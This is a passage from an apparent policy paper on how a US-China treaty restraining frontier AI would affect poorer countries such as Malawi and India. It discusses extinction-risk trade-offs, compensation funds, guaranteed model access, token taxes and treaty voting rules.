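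The paper leaves the detailed case for why India should worry about AI safety to later work, but part of it follows from the paper's definition of a catastrophe as serious damage to human wellbeing around the world. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 14.5 million Indians and 210,000 Malawians.

Even a small risk of death can outweigh the lost income. On the earlier estimate, restraint costs each Malawian $2 to $6 a year. Someone who would give up $25, about 5 percent of a typical year's income, to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying should also give up $6 to avoid a one-in-4,200 chance.

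Abungu and colleagues worry that governments will come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development and then support weak international rules. They want poorer countries in the negotiations from the start and suggest training conferences for officials. A sceptical minister might well regard those conferences as lobbying. Malawi would be safer if other countries showed restraint, whether or not it gave up anything itself. Its stake in avoiding disaster is therefore a good reason to support a treaty, but not to accept whatever terms the United States and China offer.

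### Lives lost while waiting

Others argue that delay would lead to an enormous number of deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 62 million people die every year, and that a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, likewise argues that a pause would delay medical progress and that people alive today would die as a result.

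Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. With superintelligence they have 1,400, because medicine keeps their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, the launch still raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent. The model counts only people alive today and treats the choice as now or never. In later versions, people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The best delay is then usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the required capability and then pausing briefly before full use.

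Bostrom also thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because poor people can expect to die sooner. In Bostrom's view, the younger populations of poor countries only narrow the gap in remaining years, but this seems wrong for Malawi. Bostrom's method of subtracting median age from life expectancy gives about 49 remaining years for Malawi (67 − 18) and about 36 for Japan (85 − 49). A Malawian will probably die sooner than a Japanese person of the same age, but Malawians have more years to lose in a disaster, on average, because they are younger.

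A bigger problem is that the paper sets aside how the gains would differ between countries. Suppose only a fraction a of Malawians received the new medicine. The break-even risk for Malawi would then be

x < 1 − 49 ÷ (1,400 × a + 49 × (1 − a)).

| Malawians who get the medicine | Break-even chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| All | 96.5% |
| One in ten | 73% |
| One in a hundred | 22% |
| None | 0% |

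Medicines have often reached poor countries late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but Malawi's government began providing them free only in 2004. The case against delaying a new technology is weaker for Malawians if they would have little access to it.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. Comparing that development to heart surgery also ignores consent, because a heart patient chooses the risk himself, while a few companies would be taking it for 1.45 billion Indians who had no say. But a treaty between the United States and China to restrain AI would also decide for those Indians, including some who are dying now and might prefer to take the risk.

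According to Bostrom, one way a pause could go wrong is that an exemption for national security would push AI development into the military. Countries with no frontier developers and no large defence budget would then miss out on better civilian models, while the dangerous work continued elsewhere.

### Compensation for benefits forgone

If restraint leaves each Malawian $2 to $6 a year poorer, other countries could compensate Malawi with $42 million to $126 million a year. It is less clear whether they owe Malawi this money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations, while women and babies died who could have been saved by other doctors. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 design for the three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

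A company that keeps a useful and safe model to itself is like the Chamberlen family, who kept their obstetric forceps secret. The comparison doesn't fit a treaty that prevents anyone from building the model, because nobody would have anything to share. Still, if a Malawian clinic wants to buy a service and a company wants to sell it, a government that forbids the company to develop it interferes with both. The clinic then has a stronger complaint than if the company had lost interest.

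Compensation is difficult mainly because nobody can measure what unbuilt models would have done. Americans would lose benefits too, so it isn't obvious why only Malawians should be paid. A fund could avoid both problems by ignoring individual losses. Rich countries would pay according to their means, as the Rio Declaration suggests for the environment, and the money would go where it does the most good. Penda's assistant cost four cents a patient in Kenya. At that rate, $42 million would pay for AI advice in about a billion consultations, far more than Malawi needs, so most of the money could go on computers, electricity and staff.

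Getting other countries to pay may be harder. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if other countries contributed $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was worth. It had received only about $13 million by 2013, when it gave up the plan. AI negotiators should probably expect a similar shortfall unless countries pay when they sign.

### Guaranteed access and dependence

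An alternative is to guarantee that people can use good models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom existing developers serve poorly. Under a cap on training, the collaborative could license existing models and pay for the chips to run them.

Giving every Malawian one answer a day would take 4.2 × 10²¹ operations a day with the illustrative model. About 1,200 H100s could do this at the inference speed assumed earlier, for $21 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The same service for the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries would cost about $710 million a year, less than one large training run. Many of these people are offline, and connecting them would cost far more.

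Dennis and colleagues explain how such a promise could leave a country that planned around it more vulnerable than before. The country might come to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and the supplier's government could then threaten to withdraw the model unless the country changed some other policy. Frontier states could also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer it as a concession.

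Refusing the offer would not make a country independent, though. Indian companies had no guarantee of access, and the American order in June cut off their newest model. Poorer countries would do better to accept access in a form that is hard to withdraw, such as published weights run on their own chips, or both an American and a Chinese supplier. But nobody can recall published weights, so supervised access is safest for the world even though it leaves the user most dependent. This is no reason to refuse countries the weights of models that are already public. For a model that can break into banks, supervised access may be the most a poorer country can get, and the treaty could at least require notice and a hearing before anyone cuts it off.

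Abungu and colleagues describe a partial precedent in medicine. A 1990s trade agreement required countries to protect drug patents for at least 20 years. During the HIV epidemic, developing countries pressed for more freedom, and in the 2001 Doha Declaration, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license companies to make patented drugs without the owner's consent. This helped countries with drug factories, but those without had to wait until 2003 for permission to import the copies. A similar rule for AI might let a government keep running a model after its developer stopped selling it. But other manufacturers can learn how to make a drug from its patent, while a closed model's weights stay secret, so the developer would have to deposit a copy beforehand.

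### Sharing chips, models or money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of benefit sharing: giving countries the resources to build AI, giving them access to finished systems, and giving them part of the proceeds. A cap on training reduces the value of the first kind most, because countries could not use the resources for large training runs. Chips are also worth little without engineers, data and electricity. Money is more flexible because a government can spend it on AI or on the power grid.

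One proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, under which companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high level. Under another, a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. A treaty would strengthen the case for such schemes. Companies with large models could earn more from them if nobody else were allowed to train a rival, and that extra profit would come from the treaty rather than their own work. If the extra profit were $50 billion a year, a 20 percent levy would raise $10 billion, or about $14 for each person in the low-income countries. That is more than twice the most that restraint would cost a Malawian on the earlier estimate.

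One objection to benefit sharing is that it is unnecessary because markets already spread AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread from deliberate schemes. Dennis and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's Llama 2 across more than 150 countries, and falling prices for leading models. But poorer countries could rely less on the market under a treaty that also banned research into cheaper methods.

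The more serious objection is that rich countries and companies will not keep their promises. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that the rest would go to a non-profit, but later planned to drop the cap to attract more investment. Shares that companies hand over when the treaty takes effect would be safer than promises of future profits, because the recipients would own them even if enthusiasm faded.

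Sharing can also affect the danger itself. In some models that Dennis and colleagues cite, giving technology to a country that is behind could encourage it to race, because it would have a better chance of winning. Giving it money instead makes losing less harmful without narrowing the technical gap, unless the country spends the money on catching up.

### Taxes where people use AI

A country without AI companies could still tax the people who use their products. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers study a "token tax", a surcharge on the tokens that an AI service bills to its customers. At a 10 percent rate, the government would collect 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so the company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, and smaller AI companies would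 be exempt.

The tax would raise much more in India than in Malawi. If 200 million Indians spent $10 a year each, a 10 percent tax would raise $200 million. If a million Malawians spent $5 each, it would raise $500,000, or about two cents per Malawian. Free services would raise nothing because they don't bill for tokens. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence, so Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for different languages.

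They acknowledge that companies could pass the tax on to users, which might drive away those who can barely afford AI, and that firms running open-weight models on their own chips could avoid it. Exempting cheap plans would protect poor users but leave Malawi with even less revenue. A register of large chip clusters, which the strictest treaty draft would require anyway, could help inspectors find some firms that run their own models.

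The United States could also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a regional group of countries could resist this better than a single country. That could work for India or a group of large economies, but Malawi would gain more if rich countries put part of their own AI taxes into a common fund. Those countries' parliaments would have to approve the transfer every year, so it could be no more reliable than other foreign aid.

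### A vote on setting and lifting the limit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the right to benefit from technology as separate from a right to help govern it. A country could receive generous payments and still have no say in when a limit on AI ended. Dennis and colleagues call a share in decisions "Sharing Governance" and cite a UN report on seven recent international AI initiatives. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none.

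Giving every country a vote could make a limit too slow to adjust. Compute limits need frequent revision because methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues mention one proposal for members to review the threshold at least once a year and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Some decisions also involve secrets. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) want a shared laboratory to give countries outside the race some influence and a share of the benefits, but accept that it may have to select its staff strictly to prevent misuse.

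These problems are reasons to let a small expert body make technical adjustments, but all members could still vote on whether to continue the limit. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a suitable voting rule. If its members can't reach consensus, they can tighten its limits with a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. A similar rule for AI would prevent the United States and China from deciding alone and poorer countries from outvoting everyone else.

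The result would depend heavily on what happened if a vote failed. If the limit lapsed unless both groups renewed it, poorer countries could end it by refusing, or demand payment for their agreement. That would alarm people who fear extinction. If the limit stayed until both groups agreed to lift it, rich countries could keep it forever. As a compromise, the limit could run for two more years after a failed vote and then lapse. Neither group could then keep the limit permanently without the other's agreement, but it might lapse while the danger remained.
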